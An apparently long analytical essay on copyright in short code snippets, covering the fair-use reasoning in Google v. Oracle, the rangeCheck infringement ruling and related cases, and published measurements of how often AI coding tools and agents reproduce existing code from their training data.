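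The Federal Circuit disagreed in the 2018 opinion that Google reprinted in its appendix. The judges worked from the same 2.86 million lines but had already decided that the use was not transformative. They called the third factor "at best, neutral" for Google, which had copied the organisation of the 37 packages in full. They also dismissed Judge Alsup's passing comparison of the copied lines with the size of Android, reasoning that a copier cannot make a taking smaller by adding a lot of its own material.

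### The heart of a work

Courts have sometimes ruled against copiers who took a smaller share of a work than the 0.4 per cent the majority attributed to Google. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the magazine *The Nation* had quoted 300 to 400 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, at most 0.2 per cent of a manuscript of about 200,000 words. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine because the quotations came from the heart of the book, including Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon. IPWatchdog's *License to Copy* (2021), a comment hostile to the Google ruling and published the day after it, cites the case to argue that copying a small fraction can infringe when the copier takes what makes the work valuable.

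Breyer accepted that copying even a small excerpt can be too much. His example was a one-sentence story by the Guatemalan writer Augusto Monterroso: "When he awoke, the dinosaur was still there." Copying one sentence of a novel may be insubstantial, but copying this one takes the entire story.

The declarations escaped this rule because Breyer described the heart of a work as the heart of its "creative expression", and he had already placed declaring code far from the creative core of copyright. The Federal Circuit and Thomas instead looked for the part that gave the work its value. The declarations easily meet that test, since Google itself told the jury how much they mattered to the developers it wanted to attract. Breyer's version fits *Harper & Row* better, because the 1985 Court stressed that the quotations carried Ford's distinctive expression, and *The Nation* could have reported the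 same events in its own words.

Copying even the heart of a work may be fair if the purpose requires it. 2 Live Crew copied the opening line and bass riff of "Oh, Pretty Woman", arguably the most recognisable parts of the song, and the Supreme Court accepted this in *Campbell* because listeners have to recognise the song being parodied.

The dinosaur story has parallels in software. A programmer may keep a forty-line function inside a product of a million lines and also publish it by itself as a small package. Copying the function takes 0.004 per cent of the product but all of the package. Breyer gave no general rule for deciding which of the two to measure the copying against.

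### Why 170 lines were too few

At the second trial, Google and Oracle agreed that a programmer needs only 170 lines of the declaring code to write in the Java language. Oracle also told the jury that it was fair to use the 62 classes the language depends on. Google had therefore copied 11,330 more lines than the language required, and the Federal Circuit counted this against Google.

Google relied on a Ninth Circuit rule that the amount copied does not weigh against someone who takes no more than is necessary for the intended use. The Federal Circuit replied that this rule protects only transformative uses and that "necessary" does not simply mean easier. Google had conceded that it could have written its own API, and its expert had said that relying on developers' existing knowledge was sound business practice. The court saw no right to copy a work to profit from its popularity.

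Breyer thought the Federal Circuit had described Google's objective too narrowly. He held that Google wanted programmers to be able to use their knowledge of the library, as well as write in Java, when they made programs for phones. Copying only 170 lines would have let them write in Java, but they would have had to learn new names for most of the ready-made tasks they were used to calling. The jury could have found that Google would not have achieved its objective by writing its own declarations.

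Justice Breyer drew from *Campbell* the rule that the third factor will generally favour fair use where the amount of copying was "tethered to a valid, and transformative, purpose". The court first settles the purpose, then asks whether the copier took more than that purpose required.

How much copying is justified then depends largely on how broadly a judge describes its purpose. Making the language work justifies copying 170 lines, while letting Java programmers use their skills justifies 11,500. Making Android succeed could justify copying the implementing code too, if that had saved Google a year. Breyer's reasoning did not have to go that far, because Google had written its own implementing code. A defendant who copied lines that did not serve its stated purpose could not use the argument in the same way.

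### What Android cost Oracle

Under the fourth factor, courts consider sales the owner has lost and markets the owner might reasonably have entered, including by licensing the work. In *Harper & Row*, the Supreme Court called this the most important factor, but it later told courts in *Campbell* to weigh all four together.

Oracle had substantial evidence of harm. Sun never built a successful smartphone platform, but it had licensed Java to mobile device makers, and the Federal Circuit noted testimony that Java SE was already in smartphones from BlackBerry, Danger, Nokia and SavaJe. Amazon had paid for Java on its Kindle e-reader. It chose Android for the later Kindle Fire tablet, then used the fact that Android was free to negotiate a discount on Java for its next e-reader. Thomas put the discount at 97.5 per cent. He also cited evidence that Samsung's contract with Oracle fell from $40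 million to about $1 million after Google released Android.

The majority relied on different evidence. Sun's main market was laptops and desktops, and its many attempts to move into mobile phones had failed. In 2006, before Android's release, its executives were projecting lower revenue from phones. Sun's former chief executive testified that Android was not the reason Sun had failed to build a smartphone. Witnesses distinguished smartphones from simpler "feature phones", and one phone that used Sun's software had no touchscreen. Google's economist testified that Android was a whole mobile operating system, while Java SE was only a framework for writing applications, so one could not replace the other.

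Breyer used the Kindle as evidence for Google. The simple e-reader ran Java and the more advanced Fire ran Android, which suggested two separate markets. But Amazon's discount on Java was for another e-reader, which would fall in the Java market. If Android could force down the price of Java for that device, the two competed at least to some extent. Breyer did not discuss the discount or the Samsung contract in his analysis of the fourth factor.

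A jury had found for Google, so Justice Breyer asked only what that jury could reasonably have concluded and did not have to rebut every piece of evidence against Google. The Federal Circuit had asked a similar question and decided that no reasonable jury could have found no harm. A defendant with the same record but no verdict in its favour would have a harder time, particularly since it bears the burden of proving fair use.

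The judges also disagreed about the free version of Java. Before Android's release, Sun had released the API packages under an open-source licence as OpenJDK. Alsup thought the jury could have found that Android hurt Sun no more than Sun had already expected its own free release to. The Federal Circuit pointed out that companies using OpenJDK had to give their improvements away, and that device makers did not consider it commercially viable. Amazon, for example, had moved to Android rather than OpenJDK.

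A copier who doesn't pay always deprives the owner of a licence fee, so if courts counted that fee as market harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. They therefore usually count only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The Federal Circuit thought smartphones met this test, and that Sun's failed licensing talks with Google proved its interest in them. Breyer gave the talks little weight because they had covered much more than the 37 packages, including Java's implementing code and cooperation between the two brands. That is a fair reason not to treat the whole licence fee as the price of the declarations, though it doesn't show that the declarations were worth nothing.

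### Who made Java valuable

Google's best argument on the third factor weakens its case on the fourth. Breyer said Google needed the declarations because it would have been difficult, "perhaps prohibitively so", to attract programmers to Android without them. If so, the copied lines helped Android succeed, and Oracle lost licences because Android succeeded. Google can hardly argue both that the lines were essential to Android and that Oracle's losses had nothing to do with the copying.

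Breyer dealt with this by considering the source of the lost money, because copyright does not protect an owner against every kind of loss. A savage parody may destroy demand for a song, but copyright gives the songwriter no remedy for that harm because the parody hasn't replaced the song. Breyer reasoned that copyright likewise did not protect some of the money Oracle might have collected from Android.

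Breyer reasoned that a new API or spreadsheet program attracts users because it looks or works better than others. Years later, they may stay because they have learned it and don't want to learn another. He found extensive evidence in the record that Google wanted Java for this later reason. The value therefore had much to do with the time programmers had spent on Java, and correspondingly less with Sun's investment in the API. He saw no reason to think that Congress meant the Copyright Act to protect other people's investment in learning.

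Breyer's argument could be answered with Thomas's description of Oracle's business. In that description, Oracle designed its free library to get programmers to learn it, and earned its return by charging manufacturers for access. Breyer's argument is still stronger for interfaces than for most works. Readers who love a fictional character have also invested time, but they can read another novel without retraining. Programmers who have memorised hundreds of commands would have to retrain to switch, and an owner could use that difficulty to keep charging long after it had recovered what it spent on the design.

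The ruling removed the advantage of owning the only commands that Java programmers already knew. But Google had to write its own implementing code, and a company that wants Sun's code must still license it or accept the open-source terms. IPWatchdog therefore overstates the ruling's effect when it says the copying "unequivocally destroyed" Oracle's ability to license and asks why anyone would now pay for Java.

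### Public benefit

Breyer then asked whether the public benefits of the copying were related to copyright's concern with new expression, and how important they were compared with the money Oracle was likely to lose. He reasoned that because other companies could not easily produce an API with the same appeal, enforcing the copyright would turn the declarations into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs" to which only Oracle would have the key.

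Thomas denied that any such lock existed, since Apple and Microsoft had managed without Sun's declarations. He thought a Court worried about monopoly should look at Google, which controlled the world's most widely used mobile operating system. He also argued that future creativity was irrelevant, because Oracle was seeking damages for copying Google had already stopped.

The lock argument depends on how hard the copied material is to replace. Millions of people had learned Sun's declarations, and no rival could recreate that familiarity by writing better ones. But a competent programmer can usually rewrite the body of an ordinary method, so owning one version doesn't keep anyone out of the market.

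Whether public benefit belongs under the fourth factor is disputed. Section 107 refers to the effect of the use on the work's market or value and does not mention the public. Berlowitz (2022) argues in *The Five-Factor Framework* that Breyer misread the one case he cited for the balancing, *MCA v. Wilson*, a 1981 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court rejected a fair use defence for a take-off of a song in an off-colour stage show. It did write that courts balance the public's benefit against the owner's gain, but it was drawing on earlier cases about fair use as a whole and never applied the balance to the facts under the fourth factor.

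Berlowitz also objects that the Court counted new programs written for Android twice in Google's favour, first as evidence of a transformative purpose under the first factor and again as a public benefit under the fourth. He adds that if the benefits are large enough, the fourth factor can favour a copier who has damaged the owner's market, which he calls an absurd reading of a provision about market harm. He would have courts weigh public benefits separately as a fifth factor, which the statute allows.

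The objection about double counting is more persuasive, because the overlap is visible in the opinion. The objection about absurdity is weaker in Google's case, because Breyer did not rely on public benefit alone. He also found that Sun might not have succeeded in the smartphone market anyway, and that Oracle had no claim to much of the lost revenue. He was also cautious about the method, writing that he did not say these questions "are always relevant", even for computer programs.

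Lower courts have adopted Breyer's approach of considering public benefit, but it has not helped copiers much. In the Warhol case in 2021, the Second Circuit stressed the unusual context of the Google decision but still considered public benefit, and ruled against the Warhol Foundation. The Supreme Court reviewed only the first fair use factor in that case, so it did not address the point. Also in 2021, a federal trial court in New York followed Breyer's approach in *Grant v. Trump* and refused to dismiss the musician Eddy Grant's claim over a campaign video that used his song "Electric Avenue".

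In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Second Circuit found that the public interest weighed against fair use. The Internet Archive had scanned printed books and lent digital copies online for free. According to the law firm MSK, the judges observed that any infringer can claim to help the public by widening access. They held that the public would be better off if authors were paid fairly and kept writing, so the fourth factor favoured the publishers.

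The Ninth Circuit was weighing public benefit in software cases long before 2021. When it ruled in 1992 for a company that had copied Sega's code to make compatible games, it pointed to the growth in independently designed games for Sega's console. However, it discussed that benefit under the first factor, so even courts that count public benefit have not agreed on which factor it belongs under.

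Courts also have to decide which benefits count. Breyer tied them to "the creative production of new expression", and new Android apps fit that description. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that technological progress deserves as much weight as creative progress, because the Constitution gives Congress power to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Under the usual historical reading, however, "Science" meant learning and was the basis for copyright, while "useful Arts" was the basis for patents. A faster or cheaper way to build software would then count as a benefit in a copyright case only if it also led people to write something new.

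## When a few copied lines infringe: the rangeCheck ruling

Google won on about 11,500 lines of declaring code, but in the same lawsuit it lost a dispute over nine lines of implementing code, a small routine called rangeCheck (Snippet B). Google admitted that the routine was in Android. A jury found infringement in 2012, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict in 2014. A programmer who finds someone else's short routine in her product is in a position much more like Google's in this dispute than its position in the API dispute.

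### How the nine lines reached Android

Snippet B checks that a request to sort part of a list makes sense. Suppose a list has ten entries and a program asks to sort the stretch from position 3 to position 7. The routine lets that through. If the program asks for positions 3 to 12, the list is too short. If it asks for 7 to 3, the start comes after the end, and a negative start is impossible. In each of those cases the routine stops with an error before the sorting begins. Here is a fresh version that does the same job:

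```java
static void checkSpan(int size, int start, int end) {
    boolean valid = 0 <= start && start <= end && end <= size;
    if (!valid) {
        throw new IndexOutOfBoundsException(
            "Cannot sort " + start + " to " + end + " of " + size);
    }
}
```

According to the trial judge's *Order re Copyrightability of Certain Replicated Elements* (Alsup, 2012), the engineer Joshua Bloch wrote Snippet B while working at Sun. It was part of a larger file, `Arrays.java`, in the library for the 37 disputed packages. In 2004 Bloch left for Google, where he became chief Java architect. (He was the "Java guru" whose concession about creativity helped Oracle on appeal.) Around 2007, in his spare time, he wrote two new files of sorting code, TimSort and ComparableTimSort, and included the check he had written at Sun. He meant to give the files to OpenJDK, Sun's open-source version of Java,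 and Sun accepted his TimSort file. In 2009 he worked on the Android team for about a year and contributed both files there too.

Bloch testified that rangeCheck was part of the "scaffolding" and probably the first thing he put in, because he knew TimSort was going into `Arrays.java`. That file already had the check, so the duplicate would have been unnecessary once Sun merged the two, but it stayed in Android.

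None of this gave Google a defence. An employer normally owns the copyright in code that an employee writes for the job, so Bloch had no right to reuse the nine lines he had written. A copier's good faith does not prevent infringement, although it can reduce the damages.

Oracle searched all fifteen million lines of Android. Apart from declarations and calls, it found only minor items, in 12 files by Google's count. Its expert, John Mitchell, told the jury that the two versions of rangeCheck matched even in their spacing. Some plus signs had spaces around them and others did not, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would repeat that pattern by accident.

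### Why the de minimis defence failed

Google's only defence was that the copying was de minimis, meaning too slight to count. Alsup told the jury that copying is de minimis only if it is "so meager and fragmentary" that the average audience, comparing it with the work as a whole, would not recognise it. For code, that audience is people who can read code, as Google's own lawyer had said.

Alsup also told the jury to treat the individual file as the work as a whole. `Arrays.java` has 3,179 lines, so Snippet B was less than 0.3 per cent of it. Google wanted the jury to use the whole Java platform, which Sun had registered with the Copyright Office as one work. Snippet B makes up about three in every million of the 2.8 million lines in Java's 166 packages.

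Each side found a real weakness in the other's measure. Oracle (2012) argued that if copying were measured against the whole platform, plagiarists could take a few whole files from any large project. It relied on a Ninth Circuit case that had treated one page of a 154-page magazine as a complete work. Google (2013) replied that the magazine page could stand alone, whereas `Arrays.java` does nothing without the rest of Java. A programmer can also divide a program into any number of files without changing what it does. If each file counts as a work, how much a copier has taken depends partly on how the owner divided the code.

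On 7 May 2012, the jury found that rangeCheck infringed but cleared Google over eight other files. Google had made those files by decompiling Java, which means turning compiled code back into readable source, and had used them only for testing. Four days later, Alsup (2012), in *Order Granting Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law*, overrode the jury on the eight files, holding that no reasonable jury could call the copying of entire files de minimis. He left the rangeCheck verdict in place. Three weeks later, he described rangeCheck as an "innocent and inconsequential instance of copying" that Oracle had overblown. This is consistent with his earlier ruling, because a judge must accept a verdict that a reasonable jury could reach, even if he thinks the matter is trivial.

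On appeal, the Federal Circuit relied on the routine's importance. Mitchell had tested an Android device and found that it ran rangeCheck 2,600 times just in starting up. Google had called no witness to rebut him, so the court held that the jury's finding was reasonable.

Google replied, persuasively, that the Ninth Circuit's test was how significant the copied part is to the plaintiff's work, and that start-up counts on an Android device don't show how significant rangeCheck was to Java. It added that frequent use doesn't make something significant, since the word "the" appears thousands of times in *Moby Dick* and nobody thinks it is a significant part of the novel. Oracle's more relevant figure was that other methods in Sun's own file call rangeCheck 18 times.

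Mitchell's account of what made the routine clever was also doubtful under copyright law. He agreed that a good high school programmer could write it "if told exactly what was needed", and said the interesting part was working out what the function should do. But a decision about what a function should do is an idea, which copyright does not protect. *Judge to Oracle*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, reports that Alsup, who writes code himself, interrupted Oracle's lawyer to say that rangeCheck only makes sure the numbers are within a range.

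The Federal Circuit added that Google had copied the routine "in [its] entirety". This carries little weight, since any snippet is complete if it is treated as a unit of its own. More usefully, the court rejected the idea that infringement requires copying a minimum number of lines.

### A judgment for zero dollars

Oracle received nothing for the nine lines. Its damages expert had offered no theory for them, which left statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The ordinary minimum is $750 for each infringed work. The two companies first agreed that Alsup would set the amount, but their *Second Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Copyright Damages* (2012) set it at $0 for rangeCheck and the eight test files together, so that Alsup could enter a final judgment and the appeal could go ahead. They also agreed that neither would use the figure to argue about who had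 won. The figure is therefore no guide to what a court would award for nine lines.

Google had removed the lines from the current version of Android more than a year before the trial. Oracle said Google was still distributing older versions that contained them while the trial was under way.

With no money at stake and the code replaced, Google had little reason to appeal the rangeCheck ruling further. In its first petition to the Supreme Court, Google (2014) argued that Java's method headers were a system or method of operation. The Federal Circuit's 2018 opinion, reprinted in Google (2019), describes that petition as one "on the copyrightability determination". The second petition also concerned only the API.

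Google had never claimed that copying rangeCheck was fair use, so the 2016 trial and the Supreme Court's four-factor analysis dealt only with declaring code. The lawsuit produced rulings that copying rangeCheck was infringement and that copying the interface was fair use, but no court in the case considered whether copying a snippet could be fair.

### Four ways out before fair use

Google relied on one of several doctrines that can defeat a claim over a short piece of code before a court reaches fair use. Each depends on different facts, though lawyers often conflate them.

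Under the Supreme Court's *Feist* decision, code is original only if its author created it independently and with "at least some minimal degree of creativity". A claim over code can therefore fail because the plaintiff took the routine from a textbook, or because the line is one that programmers routinely write, such as `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)`, which counts through a list. The Copyright Office's rule against registering short phrases has a similar rationale, though the Federal Circuit reads that rule narrowly.

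**Merger** depends on how many ways there were to express the idea. A line that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit has to multiply by nine-fifths and add 32, and there are only a few sensible ways to write that. Protecting one of them would come close to protecting the formula. The defence fails when real alternatives exist. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), Nintendo's game console would accept only cartridges that sent it a particular stream of data. Experts showed that a programmer could generate that stream in many ways, so Nintendo kept its copyright in its program for generating it.

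*Scènes à faire* is a French term for stock scenes, such as the saloon in a western. It covers passages that the setting makes expected, even if they could be written in many other ways. In software, the setting includes the hardware, the other programs that the code must work with, and what the Federal Circuit called "widely accepted programming practices". The defendant needs evidence of these constraints. Google's argument about the API failed because it had not shown that Sun's groupings were typical.

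**De minimis copying** is copying too small to infringe, even if the copied expression is protected. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Beastie Boys had sampled three notes from a recording of James Newton's flute piece, with a licence for the recording but not for the composition. The Ninth Circuit held that this was too little to infringe, and that trivial copying has no legal consequences "even where the fact of copying is conceded".

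Judges use "de minimis" in several senses, and the Second Circuit listed three in *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997): a violation too technical for the law to notice, a similarity too slight to be substantial, and a small amount weighed within fair use. It considered the third a misuse of the term. Oracle argued on appeal that the Ninth Circuit doesn't recognise the first sense, and cited *Norse v. Henry Holt* (1993), where that court had sent back a dispute over phrases from a poet's letters for a fair use analysis. The Federal Circuit noted the conflict between the two cases but left it unresolved because it thought Google would lose anyway. In *Bell v. Wilmott Storage* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the doctrine concerns how much was copied and does not excuse a minor use of a whole photograph. A defendant who copied a few lines from a large program can still raise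 it.

The de minimis defence is old, but the law on it remains unsettled. Silbey and Zyontz, who collected every copyright decision on the defence since the mid-nineteenth century, note that courts and parties still disagree widely about what counts as trivial.

The burden of proof also varies by circuit. The plaintiff must prove originality everywhere, though a registration certificate usually helps. In the Ninth Circuit, merger and *scènes à faire* are defences to infringement, so a copier in California needs evidence that there were few alternatives or that outside pressures dictated the code. The Sixth Circuit considers both doctrines when deciding whether copyright exists. Google cited an Eleventh Circuit decision that requires the owner to prove the importance of the copied code.

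### Snippet B under *Altai*

Most courts apply these doctrines to programs using the method from the Second Circuit's *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), whose facts resemble Bloch's story. Computer Associates' program ADAPTER handled the differences between IBM's mainframe operating systems. Digital Law Online's *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison* recounts that one of the company's employees went to work for a competitor, Altai. About 30 per cent of Altai's program OSCAR 3.4 turned out to come from ADAPTER. The trial court awarded $364,444, and Altai dropped its appeal against that part. Altai had meanwhile rewritten the program as OSCAR 3.5, which did not infringe, but it still had to pay for the copying in OSCAR 3.4.

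The method has three steps. In abstraction, the court breaks the plaintiff's program into layers, from its general purpose down to the individual lines. In filtration, it removes ideas and other unprotected material, such as code dictated by outside requirements. In comparison, it asks whether the defendant copied a substantial part of what is left.

The full method is meant for cases where the defendant imitated a program's structure without copying its text. The Federal Circuit noted that when a defendant admits copying a distinct portion word for word, a court can skip most of the method and concentrate on filtration. Verbatim snippets fall into that category.

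Filtration removes most of Snippet B. Its purpose, to keep a sort inside the list, is an idea. The conditions it tests follow from that purpose, because any correct check must reject a request that starts below zero, runs past the end or goes backwards. Java supplies standard error types for such failures. The programmer Philip Greenspun, explaining *Altai*, gives similar examples of what to remove, such as a call that is the only way to do something through a standard library. He adds that lawyers and experts will find plenty to argue about in "widely accepted programming practices."

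The remaining elements are the order of the tests, the wording of an error message, the names of the inputs and the uneven spacing. The names are short phrases, which copyright doesn't protect. The spacing is strong evidence of copying, but it is unlikely to count as creative because nobody chose it for a reason.

A defendant could plausibly argue that nothing worth protecting remains. Oracle could answer that `checkSpan` does the same job with almost none of the same text, so Bloch's wording was not forced on him. The defendant's argument is stronger only if the remaining choices are too slight to be creative at all. Google never argued that the routine lacked protected expression, so no court tested that. The rangeCheck ruling is therefore good authority that nine copied lines can be too many to ignore, but very weak authority that a bounds check is creative enough for copyright protection.

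### Other small takings of code

Four other appeals courts have ruled on the copying of small amounts of code: the Fifth Circuit in *Vault v. Quaid*, the Ninth in *Sega v. Accolade*, the Third in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Grace* and the Sixth in *Lexmark v. Static Control*.

| Case | Copied | Set against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vault* (1988) | 30 characters | 80 pages of source code | No infringement |
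| *Sega* (1992) | 20 bytes plus the letters S-E-G-A | Accolade's games, at least 500,000 bytes each | Fair use, and the code probably unprotected |
| *Dun & Bradstreet* (2002) | 27 lines | About 525,000 lines | Infringement |
| *Lexmark* (2004) | Programs of 37 and 55 bytes | The whole of each program | Injunction lifted |
| rangeCheck (2014) | 9 lines | A file of 3,179 lines | Infringement |

The percentage of code copied does not predict the outcome. The defendant in *Dun & Bradstreet* lost after copying about 0.005 per cent of the code, while the defendant in *Lexmark* copied the entire program and came out ahead.

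In both *Sega* and *Lexmark*, the winner had copied code that a machine required. Sega's console would not run a game unless the cartridge contained a short piece of start-up code. Accolade, a rival games maker, copied that code and wrote its own games. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said the code was so short that it was "probably unprotected under the words and short phrases doctrine". Google cited the footnote in 2012 as a holding about Java's declarations, but it is weaker than that because the court said "probably" and was ruling on fair use.

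Lexmark's printers worked only with cartridges whose chip carried a tiny program that estimated the remaining toner. Static Control copied the program onto chips for refilled cartridges. The printer ran a calculation over the program's bytes and rejected the cartridge if the result was wrong, so the code also served as a password. The trial judge had granted an injunction because a programmer could have estimated toner in other ways. The Sixth Circuit thought those alternatives were irrelevant because the printer would have rejected a cartridge with a different program.

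Grace Consulting serviced payroll software for Dun & Bradstreet's customers and sold its own programs for producing W-2 forms, the annual wage statements that American employers issue. A jury found for Grace, but the Third Circuit reversed the verdict and found infringement in *Dun & Bradstreet Software Services, Inc. v. Grace Consulting, Inc.* (2002). The court considered the significance of the copied lines as well as their number. Like the Federal Circuit, it judges merger by the choices available to the original author. The law firm Paul, Weiss cites the decision as an example of the liberal protection federal courts have mostly given programmers.

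### Why no number of lines is safe

Courts look at the importance of what was copied because length is a poor measure of what an author contributed. Music cases show this most clearly. In 1924, Judge Learned Hand found infringement over a figure of eight notes. In 1987, the Ninth Circuit let a claim proceed that might have come down to six notes, and said in that case, *Baxter v. MCA*, that "no bright line rule exists" about how much similarity is allowed. Copying three notes in *Newton* did not infringe because listeners would not have recognized the composer's work in them.

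A memorable phrase in a song matters because of how it sounds, which copyright protects, but a line of code usually matters because of what it does. If a court measures importance by how often a device runs a routine, as the Federal Circuit was willing to do, it will rank basic housekeeping code highest, even though that code contains the least expression. It would be better to consider only the code that survives filtration and measure how much of the owner's creative work it represents. Nine lines of an unusual compression algorithm could then matter a great deal, and Snippet B hardly at all.

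A programmer who copies nine lines is badly placed to judge whether the copying infringes. The outcome can depend on whether a court compares the snippet with a single file or the whole platform, how many other methods call it, whether its author could have written it differently, and what an expert says at trial. The programmer can count the lines, but most of the other facts are in the owner's code and records.

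## How and how often AI coding tools reproduce existing code

Joshua Bloch knew that rangeCheck was a routine he had written before, but a programmer who accepts nine lines from an AI coding tool usually doesn't know whether they match someone else's code. The tool may have given her a new routine, a standard one that thousands of people have written, or a passage from a particular project with its comments intact.

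Published figures for how often AI coding tools reproduce existing code range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to one whole project in six. They differ so much mainly because researchers gave the tools different tasks and counted different things as a match.

### How a model comes to repeat code

Coding tools such as GitHub Copilot run on large language models, which write one token (a short word, part of a longer word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the tool adds one to the text, and the process repeats. In training, the developer uses a huge quantity of text to adjust the model until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that came next in that text. The model has no library of files to consult when it writes.

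An AI coding tool can reproduce a passage exactly if the correct token is very probable at every step. If the tool picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and each correct token has a probability of 90 per cent, it will reproduce a 60-token passage about once in 550 tries. At 99 per cent, it will do so more than half the time.

Models are more likely to reproduce code that is repeated in their training data. Albert Ziegler studied this during Copilot's early development, in a report for GitHub (2021). GitHub showed the model each file only once, so it could memorize a passage only if many files contained it. Ziegler found 41 cases of what he called recitation. Every recited passage appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot began an empty file with the GNU General Public License (GPL), which had appeared about 700,000 times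 in its training data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) also attributes the memorization of licence texts to how often repositories include them, but reports that models memorize documentation, data structures and unique snippets too.

Copying also depends on the prompt. Copilot recited training code mostly near the start of a file, when it had little context. Later in a file, the programmer's own names and structure make the context unlike anything in the training data, and Ziegler found that the suggestions became unique too. But a prompt can also lead to copying if it points to a single source, for instance by opening with an unusual function name that only one well-known program uses.

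To extract memorized text, researchers give the model the opening of a file they know was in the training data and check whether it produces the rest. An ordinary user describes a task without a particular file in mind. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) points out that success in targeted extraction doesn't predict what a model produces in standard use.

Extraction tests show what a model could produce, and an average can hide extensive memorization of individual works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized perhaps 0.6 per cent of the sequences in a large collection of books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average for code could likewise hide a few projects that a model has memorized almost entirely.

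### Memorized code and commonplace code

Matching text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. A model that has learned how Java works can write a common line such as `if (a > b) return a;` without copying it, just as a programmer can.

Ziegler separated memorized code from commonplace code by reading the matches. He set aside long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, and code that had only one obvious form, such as the usual way to read a list from a Wikipedia page with a popular Python package. The remaining matches had some specific overlap in code or comments, and he called them recitations. Other readers might have sorted the matches differently, so GitHub published the data.

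Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, replaced this judgement with a comparison. They used open models whose developers had published copies saved at different stages of training. They gave an earlier and a later copy the same prompt, taken from code the model was trained on between the two stages. If only the later copy completed the function nearly word for word, they counted the function as memorized. If both did, the match could be due to general coding ability.

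Comparing the late copy of the model with an earlier one greatly lowered the measured rate of memorization. The late copy of OLMo-3-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, reproduced 1.6 per cent of one set of Python functions nearly word for word. But the earlier copy had already reproduced 1.2 per cent, and only 0.5 per cent passed the test for memorization. For functions in the language Rust, the earlier copy alone reproduced 4.3 per cent.

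The method may also exclude some real memorization, because the earlier copy's training data could have included near-identical code. Both copies would then be reproducing memorized code. So 0.5 per cent is a cautious figure for that set.

### What the measurements found

Ziegler's study is still the best evidence about ordinary use, because it covers what Copilot suggested to people doing their jobs. Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in an internal trial, and Ziegler examined all 453,780 Python suggestions it made up to 7 May 2021. A suggestion counted as a match if it shared at least 60 consecutive "words" with the training code, including any the programmer had already typed. Brackets and other symbols counted as words, but spaces and line breaks did not. An average line had ten such words, so the minimum match was about six lines.

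The search found 473 matches, or 0.1 per cent of suggestions. Removing near-duplicates left 185, and removing commonplace code left 41 recitations. That is about one suggestion in 11,000, or one recitation for every ten weeks in which somebody used Copilot for Python. The sample covered only one language and one company's staff, the model is long out of date, and GitHub was measuring its own product.

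Academic researchers then began testing models directly. *CodeIPPrompt* (2023) uses prompts built from licensed code to see whether a model will produce something close to the original. Washington University in St. Louis' *Analyzing generative AI's copyright crisis* describes it as the first automated platform for testing how much such code models generate. Its developers found that models may often generate code closely resembling copyrighted material, according to *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025). This doesn't contradict Ziegler, because the prompts in *CodeIPPrompt* were meant to provoke copying. *LiCoEval*, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models comply with the licences on existing code.

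Meeus and colleagues also gave their models a strong hint by including the function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it in the prompt. They chose functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained logic an author might want to protect, usually 5,000 for each combination of language and source. Across four models and five languages, 0.3 to 1.0 per cent of the functions passed the test for near-verbatim memorization. A version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, memorized up to 50 per cent less than the 32-billion version, so larger commercial models may well memorize more.

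The most recent evidence concerns agents, which write whole projects instead of finishing a function. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen leading models on 186 written specifications, each based on a public GitHub project. The agents started with an empty folder and no internet connection, so any text in their code that matched the original project came from the model or from chance.

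The researchers took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code and calculated what share also occurred in the original project. Three of Anthropic's models had by far the most overlap. It exceeded 50 per cent on 30 of the 186 projects for Claude Fable 5, 25 for Claude Opus 5 and 24 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 exceeded 75 per cent on 13 projects, and all three models exceeded 97 per cent on at least one. Eight of the thirteen models never reached 50 per cent on any project. The highest overlap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 14 per cent.

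A twelve-token window is short enough that commonplace code produces some matches. The standard loop opening `for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {` has 15 tokens, so it alone produces four. But all thirteen models worked from the same specifications and would have shared the same commonplace code. When one model matches 98 per cent of its windows and others match less than a quarter, memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

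These agents didn't need to recite to succeed. For the three Anthropic models, the projects with heavy overlap passed their tests at rates between 0.6 points below and 9.6 points above the rest, so whether a project works doesn't show whether its code is original. Ding and colleagues work at Meta, whose own model had the lowest peak, at 11 per cent, but their method is simple enough for others to repeat.

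Their percentage is the share of the agent's code that matches, while the third fair use factor concerns the share of the original that the copier took. The agents generally wrote much less code than the original projects contained, so a 90 per cent overlap might cover a much smaller share of the copyrighted work.

### How the length of a match changes the rate

| Measurement | What counts as a match | Rate |
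|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2021 | At least 60 consecutive words | 0.1% of suggestions |
| GitHub, 2021, after sorting by hand | The same, without duplicates and commonplace code | 0.009% of suggestions |
| GitHub, 2022 | More than about 150 characters | About 1% of suggestions |
| Meeus and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly the whole function, and only after training on it | 0.3–1.0% of functions |
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | More than half of all 12-token windows | 0–16% of projects, depending on the model |

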